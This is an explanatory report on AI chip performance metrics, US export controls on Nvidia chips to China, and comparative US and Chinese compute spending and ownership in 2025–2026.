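# Compute spending and demand for advanced AI chips in the United States and China, 2025–2026

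## What is an AI accelerator, and how do export rules measure its power?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the calculations that artificial intelligence models require. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres to train AI models and then run them for users. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. In 2025 and 2026 American companies bought far more AI chips than Chinese companies, whose supply depended on US licences, Beijing's import limits and how much Chinese factories could produce. Much of the argument over the US restrictions is about how much computing power, or compute, a given chip provides, which no single number fully measures.

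### Arithmetic, memory and links

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying those parameters by other numbers and adding up the results. The general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer does a few of these calculations at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working at once. Many accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), and the industry still uses that name for chips that aren't used for graphics.

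To train a model, chips process huge amounts of text and adjust the model's parameters step by step until it predicts the text well. Inference is running the finished model for users. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes two. So training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia H200, a chip from 2024, would need about two centuries to do this at its top 16-bit speed. Ten thousand of them would need about a week, and longer in practice, because no cluster runs at top speed.

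Those ten thousand chips have to exchange results at every step, because each handles only a share of the text or a slice of the model. If the links between them are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Nvidia's own link, NVLink, moves a combined 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in and out of each H200. The standard PCIe 5.0 slot that connects a card to an ordinary computer moves about 128 GB/s.

Inference runs into a different limit, memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor. To generate one token with a model of the simplest design, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory. At 8 bits each, 70 billion parameters fill 70 gigabytes. The H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second, so one pass takes about 15 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for that token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. With a single user, the arithmetic units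 are therefore idle nearly all the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, since one pass through the parameters can serve them all. On these figures, an H200 could serve about 200 users at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck, ignoring the extra memory that each conversation needs.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designed the H200 but owns no chip factory, so TSMC makes the processor on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes beside it. HBM is a stack of memory chips with wiring running vertically through it. Each stack needs more than a thousand data connections to the processor, far too many for an ordinary circuit board, so TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC calls its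 version CoWoS. Server makers then install the packaged chips, typically eight to a machine, and a data-centre operator adds power, cooling and the network that connects thousands of machines.

Capacity for several of these steps is scarce. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), from the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, lists three possible bottlenecks for the H200: wafers from TSMC's N4 production process, CoWoS packaging, and HBM3E, the generation of memory the chip uses. Extra Chinese demand therefore competes directly with Nvidia's existing customers for limited supply.

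Some Nvidia cards avoid the wait for HBM and CoWoS. The RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card from September 2026, needs neither because it uses GDDR7, a graphics memory that sits on an ordinary circuit board. But it does need Nvidia's GB202 processor, which is also used in the GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card and has become hard to get. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* relays an account that one manufacturer of Nvidia cards could no longer order the processor-and-memory kit for the RTX 5090 or even join a waiting list for it.

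### Total processing performance

The United States introduced export controls on 7 October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance programmes. The first rules cut China off from chips such as Nvidia's A100, which dated from 2020, as Becher recounts in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies them on the grounds that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems.

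In that first version BIS restricted a chip only if it had both high processing power and fast links. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and almost the same arithmetic for AI work. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and built the rule around total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the figure on a data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. The H200 shows it well:

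- at 8 bits, 1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 = about 15,800
- at 16 bits, 989 trillion operations per second × 16 = about 15,800

If the results differ, the highest one counts. For the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, the result is 296 × 8, or about 2,400.

Nvidia reduced the H20's computing power to keep it below the licensing thresholds in the 2023 export rule, but left it with fast memory and full-speed NVLink. Under that rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was 4,800 or more. A chip with a lower TPP could also need one, depending on its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This second measure covers small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. The lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20's exact TPP is 2,368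 and its processor measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. It therefore fell just below the TPP threshold in the first case and below the density threshold in the second.

The H200 can perform about 6.7 times as many dense operations per second as the H20, 1,979 trillion against 296 trillion. Dense figures assume that the chip skips nothing, and BIS counts only dense operations. TechInsights gives a ratio of 13, which others often repeat, but it compares the H20's dense figure with Nvidia's 3,958 trillion for the H200, which assumes sparsity. Sparsity is a technique in which the chip skips parameters that are zero. On Nvidia's hardware, two of every four neighbouring parameters have to be zero, and the advertised speed then doubles. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025), from a chip maker that prefers to quote dense figures itself, warns that sparsity tends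 to make a model less accurate and takes extra effort in training.

The H200's 6.7-fold advantage in TPP overstates its lead over the H20 for some work. Its memory is only 1.2 times as fast, so a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model would get at most about 69 tokens per second from an H200 and 57 from an H20. The gap widens as users are added, because the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at fewer than 40 users. Training comes closest to the full 6.7 ratio because it relies heavily on arithmetic throughout. When analysts add up mixed chips as "H200-equivalents" by dividing each chip's TPP by the H200's, an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H200. That is a fair estimate for training but understates the H20 for much inference.

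BIS has since brought memory into its rules. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20 and, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025), for any chip with equivalent memory bandwidth or interconnect performance. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made case-by-case licences possible for the H200. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. The law firm Pillsbury explains total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the processor and its memory. Applicants must also report the speed of the chip's links, the amount of memory in the package and the peak power draw, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's capabilities before export.

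The table lists five chips that matter most to trade between the two countries. The figures come from the manufacturers, except for TPP, which is calculated from them. Link speeds combine both directions.

| Chip | Year | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | about 2,400 | 96 GB HBM3 | 4,000 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | about 15,800 | 141 GB HBM3E | 4,800 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
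| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 54,000–60,000, depending on version | 288 GB HBM3E | 8,000 GB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 | 2026 | about 6,700 at the RTX 5090's speed; probably held below 4,800 | 84 GB GDDR7 | 1,398 GB/s | PCIe 5.0 only, about 128 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,000 | 128 GB HBM2E | 3,200 GB/s | Huawei's own link, about 784 GB/s |

The B300's TPP is very high because the chip is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic; at 8 bits it would score about 36,000 to 40,000. The B300 far exceeds both 2026 limits. Huawei's 910C, the main Chinese alternative, has about three quarters of the H200's TPP and two thirds of its memory bandwidth. These are theoretical peaks, and how much of that performance a customer gets depends heavily on software.

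### What keeps the RTX PRO 5500 exportable

Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 5500 for workstations, but Chinese companies want it for data centres. The marketing-software company Weimob plans a cluster of roughly 5,000, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) describes the card as fully compliant with the US restrictions. The most likely reason it complies is its memory bandwidth, although its TPP must also be a factor.

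The 2023 rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, provided that their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX PRO 5500 appears to exceed that limit. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* (2026) reports that it has the same 21,760 cores as the RTX 5090 and comparable performance. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,676 without, which gives a TPP of about 6,700. At that level, Nvidia would need a licence or an exception that requires it to notify BIS.

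Core count alone does not determine TPP, though. Nvidia has sold a version of the gaming card in China, the RTX 5090 D, that keeps every core but limits AI arithmetic to a TPP of about 4,750. It has probably limited the workstation card in a similar way. The card would still need its workstation label to avoid the rule. Its GB202 processor has an area of about 750 square millimetres, so even a TPP of 4,750 gives a performance density of 6.3, far above the 1.6 at which the rule begins to cover data-centre chips with that TPP.

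The evidence on memory bandwidth is much stronger. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the April restrictions set the limit at 1.4 terabytes per second (1,400 GB/s). The RTX PRO 5500 runs at 1,398 GB/s, which TechRadar calculates is 22 per cent below the RTX 5090's 1,792. A narrower memory connection explains only part of the cut. The card has 28 memory modules across the two sides of the board, which suggests a 448-bit connection, against 512 bits on the RTX 5090. At the RTX 5090's memory speed, that would still give 1,568 GB/s. PNY, one of Nvidia's partners, lists the width as 416 bits, as Lilly notes in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (2026), and that would give 1,456 GB/s. With either width, Nvidia must also have slowed the memory, and it is hard to see an engineering reason for stopping 2 GB/s below the reported limit.

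Complying with the export rules makes the card slow at inference for a single user. The 70-billion-parameter model fits in its 84 gigabytes of memory, but the card could generate no more than about 20 tokens per second with it, roughly a third of the H20's rate. Larger models have to be split across several cards, which exchange data over PCIe at about a seventh of the speed of the H20's NVLink.

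## How much are American and Chinese companies spending on compute?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Alibaba and Tencent, China's two largest listed internet companies, spent about $20 billion. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as land, buildings, servers and chips. Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own, so analysts use capex as a rough guide to how much compute each one is buying.

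### The American hyperscalers

Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, Alphabet (Google's parent) $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that their combined spending was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier. All four are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, and all except Meta rent out much of their data-centre capacity. The Alphabet and Microsoft figures match the company results reported in Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Amazon's figure includes finance leases, which are much like buying equipment in instalments.

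The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026: Amazon about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Nusca (2026) says in *Amazon's eye-watering spending is overshadowing growth* that most of it will go on data centres. In January their combined guidance was about $640 billion, and by the end of September they had spent more than $515 billion. They reported spending about $413 billion in total for 2025, so their spending is on course to rise by 75 to 80 per cent. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

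Oracle is the fifth large American builder. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, a tally on a data-graphics site, puts spending by all five companies at $443 billion in 2025, which leaves about $30 billion for Oracle. In December 2025, Oracle forecast spending of about $50 billion for its financial year ending in May 2026. At that rate, it adds roughly 7 per cent to the other four companies' total.

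The AI labs' compute contracts mostly don't belong in the sum, because OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. When Microsoft builds a data centre to fulfil that contract, the cost appears in Microsoft's capex, so adding OpenAI's payments would count the same servers twice. A fuller American total would add the other companies that own data centres, such as CoreWeave, a cloud provider, and SpaceX, which owns the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year.

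### The Chinese companies

Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The company attributed the increase to a faster expansion of computing capacity, more expensive chip components, extra general-purpose processors for AI agents, and the uneven timing of purchases, according to *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026). The unevenness shows in Alibaba's quarterly capex, which fell from 38.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025 to 26.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba's cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill*, and then jumped to 67.7 billion in the next quarter.

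In February 2025 Alibaba announced a plan to invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Its capex in the six quarters from April 2025 comes to about 244 billion yuan, equal to nearly two thirds of the planned amount in half the time. Some of that spending falls outside the plan, but most of it probably counts. In the four quarters to September 2025, Alibaba put its AI and cloud capex at about 120 billion yuan, out of total capex of about 127 billion.

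Tencent's increase came later and was much steeper. Its capex reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up from 13.0 billion a year earlier and above the 55.4 billion analysts had forecast. Capex for the first nine months was 166.2 billion yuan, up about 179 per cent, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Tencent paid 65.1 billion yuan in cash for capex during the quarter, much of it as prepayments. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, told analysts that prepayments had been abnormally high for two quarters and that cash spending would stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

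ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may spend as much as either of them, but it is private and publishes no comparable accounts. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance had a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, up from about 150 billion in 2025, and that 85 billion of the 2026 budget was for AI chips. Baidu's capex was far smaller, at about 8 billion yuan (little more than $1 billion) in 2024.

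China's three state-owned telecom operators also build data centres. They planned combined capex of about 290 billion yuan for 2025, most of it for telephone and broadband networks. China Mobile, the largest, set aside 37.3 billion yuan of this for computing.

Spending on state-backed computing centres is even harder to estimate, because the government sets its targets in terms of capacity. A national programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" places data centres in inland provinces with cheap power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the programme aimed to raise national capacity to 300 billion billion operations per second in 2025, and counts 60 centres built for AI as of 2023. The target refers to 32-bit arithmetic, while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so it is hard to convert into a number of AI chips, let alone dollars.

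### The ratio in dollars

The table gives capex in billions of dollars. Full-year 2026 figures for American companies are company guidance. Alibaba and Tencent give no guidance, so their 2026 totals use third-quarter spending as the estimate for the fourth quarter. The ByteDance figures come entirely from the press report. The table converts yuan at the rates in Alibaba's accounts, 7.12 to the dollar for 2025 and 6.70 for 2026.

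| Company | 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 36 | 79 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 24 | 51 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 35 | 45 | 170 |
| Meta | 72 | 19 | 35 | 135–145 |
| **Four American companies** | **413** | **114** | **210** | **720–740** |
| Alibaba | 17.4 | 4.4 | 7.5 | about 29 |
| Tencent | 11.1 | 1.8 | 12.1 | about 37 |
| **Alibaba and Tencent** | **28.5** | **6.2** | **19.7** | **about 66** |
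| ByteDance (press report) | about 21 | – | – | about 24 |
| Ratio, without ByteDance | 14 | 18 | 11 | 11 |
| Ratio, with ByteDance | 8 | – | – | 8 |

The ratio fell from 18 to 11 between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. This comparison overstates the decline, because Tencent bought unusually little in the earlier quarter. Over full years, the ratio fell from about 14 to 11.

With ByteDance included, the ratio is about 8 in both years. But ByteDance made its 2026 plan before Alibaba and Tencent sharply raised their spending, and it may well have raised its own since. If it spends 250 billion yuan instead of 160 billion, the 2026 ratio drops to about 7. So the Chinese companies have probably narrowed the gap in relative terms, though how much depends heavily on ByteDance, which doesn't publish its accounts. In absolute terms, the gap has widened by hundreds of billions of dollars.

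### Why dollars are a poor measure of chips

Much of this money doesn't buy chips. Alphabet said about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. Amazon's cloud unit accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of spending, and much of the remainder went on warehouses and the like. Tencent's capex covers land-use rights, office campuses and intellectual property as well as servers. Tencent is also prepaying for equipment that may arrive much later.

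Leases can keep a data centre out of capex altogether. Meta owns 20 per cent of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that have not yet begun.

For Chinese companies, the larger omission from capital spending figures is the computing capacity they rent abroad. In 2026 it was equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Chinese companies usually record the rent as an operating cost. If they rent from an American hyperscaler, the chips count as American capital spending.

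A dollar also buys less compute in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings. As a rough comparison, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Alphabet's total capex from 2022 to 2025 was about $208 billion. Even if all of it had gone on AI compute, the cost would have been about $42,000 per H100-equivalent. The comparison favours the American side because Google designs most of its AI chips itself and avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on them. Still, the nearly twofold difference suggests that the spending ratio understates the American advantage in chips bought.

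Cheap electricity and faster construction partly make up for this. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that the country's vast expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026) describe in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* how Huawei is using that power to compensate for less efficient chips. Horinger's computing equipment draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for an actual H100 and its share of the server. Cheap power lowers the cost of running a Chinese data centre once it has chips, but barely affects capex.

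### Who has the compute

Counting chips avoids most of these accounting problems. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates from each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. This unit is interchangeable with the H200-equivalent because the H200 has more memory than its predecessor, the H100, but the same arithmetic speed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70 per cent. Google alone owned about a quarter, nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch first estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, then divides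 them among owners using company accounts, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres.

Epoch AI finds a higher Chinese share of AI compute when it counts chips by location rather than by owner. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent in China. The estimate relies on customs records and includes chips made in China.

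Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so Chinese companies' 5 per cent is about 1 million. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought another 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding these raises China's share to about 8 per cent, with a range from about 6 to 13 per cent. The world total is also uncertain, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 17.1 million.

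SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, suspects that the real amount is towards the upper end. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.3 kilowatts each, that would be more than a million H100s, and newer chips would provide more compute for the same power. Their public evidence is a large mismatch in trade statistics, but those statistics also cover ordinary servers. Only the firm's clients can see the full data.

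Some other published estimates of China's share are higher because they measure different things. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same Epoch ownership data but counts gigawatts of power, which puts China at around 11 per cent. Chinese chips use more electricity per calculation, so this measure overstates China's share of computing capacity. An older dataset, Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, gave China 15 per cent and the United States about three quarters in May 2025. It covers only the large clusters of chips that researchers could identify, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China discloses so little. The difference between 15 per cent in one dataset and 10 per cent in another therefore doesn't prove a decline. Epoch's ownership data is better evidence of one, because it shows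 China's share falling over time under a single method.

All the ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and this market changes quickly. Stanford HAI finds that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, more than half of the compute in place by December 2026 would have been added that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. The surge in Chinese spending in mid-2026 could therefore change the ownership shares fairly quickly if it results in working chips.

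Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) makes the broadest comparison, between compute installed in the United States and all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent or smuggle. By this measure, the United States has about six or seven times as much. Rhodium expects the ratio to reach twelve in 2027 if Washington strictly enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws H200 licences. The United States has not yet achieved that level of enforcement.

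### Is the limit money or chips?

In 2025, Chinese companies' spending was limited mostly by the supply of chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that November that demand for AI services was growing faster than the company could deploy servers, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba Shares Dip Despite Stronger AI-Driven Cloud Sales for September Quarter*. Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies* reports that he also called the company's 380-billion-yuan plan a bit conservative. Yet Alibaba's capex fell in the September quarter and in the two that followed. Tencent told analysts the same November that its 2025 capex would be lower than planned, and blamed the supply of AI chips. Cash may also have limited Alibaba's spending, because the company was losing money in a price war over fast delivery. Tencent was highly profitable, so a lack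 of cash doesn't explain its lower capex.

The sharp rise in 2026 shows that both companies found more equipment to buy, but advanced chips were still scarce. On Tencent's November 2026 call, its president, Martin Lau, said that the latest limits on supply were an obstacle for every Chinese company, whether it built data centres at home or rented capacity overseas. *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) reports that Lau expected training to suffer and Tencent's next model to take longer. He was much less worried about inference, which he thought domestic chips could fully support. Mitchell added that the restrictions had not yet hurt Tencent's cloud business, and that Chinese chips now generated far more tokens than he would have expected a year earlier. Lau's admission about training is more telling than the other remarks, because executives have an obvious reason to reassure investors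 about domestic supply.

Alibaba was more pessimistic, with Wu saying on 19 November that changes in compute policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its overall investment plan. He also expected new export controls to affect products and services in 2027, and set a target of 30 to 45 per cent growth in cloud revenue for that year, compared with 53 per cent in the latest quarter, as 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. The link he drew between policy and investment suggests that a shortage of money is not the only limit on Alibaba's spending.

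Even so, money is getting tighter. Alibaba's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capex, was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the third quarter. Its net income had fallen by 76 per cent a quarter earlier, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). The company raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares in August, and Wu doesn't expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028. Lau said that equipment was expensive in 2026 and 2027 and that he expected much lower prices in 2028, which gives Tencent a reason to postpone purchases where it can.

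American companies face both limits too, though they spend much more. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded in May that chip production was limiting the whole buildout. Chinese companies may be legally barred from buying chips that American companies only have to wait for.

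Even with unlimited access to chips, the Chinese companies would spend far less than the American ones, because they are much smaller businesses. Tencent's capex in the third quarter was 39 per cent of its revenue, the same share as Amazon's, but Amazon's revenue was more than six times as large. Alibaba's share was 19 per cent. If it had also been 39 per cent, the two Chinese companies would together have spent about $28 billion in the quarter, less than a seventh of what the four American companies spent.

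## Which AI chips has Washington allowed Nvidia to sell to China?

The H200 is the most powerful Nvidia data-centre chip that Chinese companies can buy with US permission. At the start of 2025 the US did not allow them to buy it, while the much weaker H20 needed no licence. By December 2026 both chips needed a licence, and Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. The executive branch made nearly all the changes in between, through published rules, unpublished letters and announcements by President Donald Trump. By then Congress was close to setting its own limits.

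### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It changed little for China because advanced chips already faced a presumption of denial there, meaning that BIS would refuse a licence unless the applicant could show a strong reason to grant it. The rule mainly targeted other countries, where Chinese companies could rent chips and smugglers could buy them.

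The rule let the United States and 18 allies keep buying AI chips almost freely, while countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained barred. It limited each of the other 120 or so countries to 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s, though companies that met US security standards could get more. The rule would also have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed AI models.

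Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The agency argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The national limits therefore never applied, and older, looser rules continued to govern chips in third countries.

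### The H20 ban and its reversal

BIS stopped sales of the H20 without publishing a rule. The agency can require a single company to get a licence for a named product by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The chip fell just below the thresholds in the 2023 rule, so the government instead cited the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, faced the same requirement for its MI308.

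Nvidia had few customers for the H20 outside China. It first warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips in stock and supplies it had committed to buy, then wrote off $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth.

Three months later Trump changed course. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president, and days later, on 14 July, the company announced that the government had assured it of licences. The licence requirement stayed in force, but BIS began approving applications in August. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and linked the decision to a trade agreement on rare-earth magnets.

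On 11 August Trump confirmed that, in return for the approvals, Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales, and said that he had first asked for 20. The legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of most of BIS's powers, forbids fees for licence applications. A company that needs a licence is in a poor position to refuse such terms, which weakens any defence that Nvidia and AMD agreed to them. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

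Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025. The US government's 15 per cent share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

### Trump's decision on the H200

In the autumn of 2025 Nvidia was seeking permission to sell China the B30A, a much better chip than the H20. The B30A was a cut-down chip from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300. With about half the B300's processing power, it would have had a TPP of 27,000 to 30,000, nearly twice the H200's. The Wall Street Journal reported that, before Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick advised him against allowing the sale. Trump did not approve the chip.

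Trump settled on the H200, a generation older than Blackwell. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. The offer extended to AMD's MI325X, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra, but not to Blackwell or its successor, Rubin. Trump said the policy would benefit American workers, manufacturers and taxpayers.

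David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, was the administration's best-known advocate of selling to China, because he did not want to leave the market to Huawei. Rubio and Greer favored restrictions, at least on Blackwell chips. Lutnick publicly defended H20 sales but, according to the Journal, privately opposed selling the B30A.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), already led the agency when it restricted the H20. He later defended H200 sales in a BIS press release as a way to strengthen the American technology industry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that he pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. This indicates that the staff were moving more slowly than he wanted, but doesn't establish that they opposed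 the sales.

### The January 2026 rule

Trump's announcement had no legal effect until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended its regulations. It did so in a final rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, without first asking for public comment. For the chips it covers, the rule replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, under which officials can still refuse an application. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year.

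The rule sets limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 GB/s for memory bandwidth, and the H200 is about a quarter below both. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS probably chose the TPP limit with that chip in mind. Nvidia's older H100 is also within the limits.

A chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. This prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip for China that falls just under the limits, as it did with the H800 and the H20 under earlier rules.

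BIS reviews an application case by case only if the exporter certifies that it meets a series of conditions. Otherwise, the old presumption of denial applies.

Under the US export rule, sales to China must not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including models it isn't exporting. They must also not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. These conditions are hard for Nvidia to meet because TSMC makes Blackwell chips on a version of the process it uses for the H200, and American buyers were already waiting for chips in 2026. But the rule allows for "normal lead times", so Nvidia could argue that a wait of several months is not a delay.

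A company's exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's American launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had supplied 1 million H200s to American users, for example, it could send 500,000 to China. Sales of other models don't count, so the allowance for the H200 will stop growing as American customers move to newer chips.

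The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures, and name any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not give a customer the parameters of a model trained on them unless the application names that customer or BIS agrees.

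**Testing.** The independent laboratory must check every shipment on American soil, though it may test only a sample that it picks from each batch.

The tests are much easier to enforce than the customer checks. A laboratory can measure a chip's memory bandwidth, but Nvidia has to rely largely on its Chinese customer for information about who will use the chip. BIS can try to verify that information, though it needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China.

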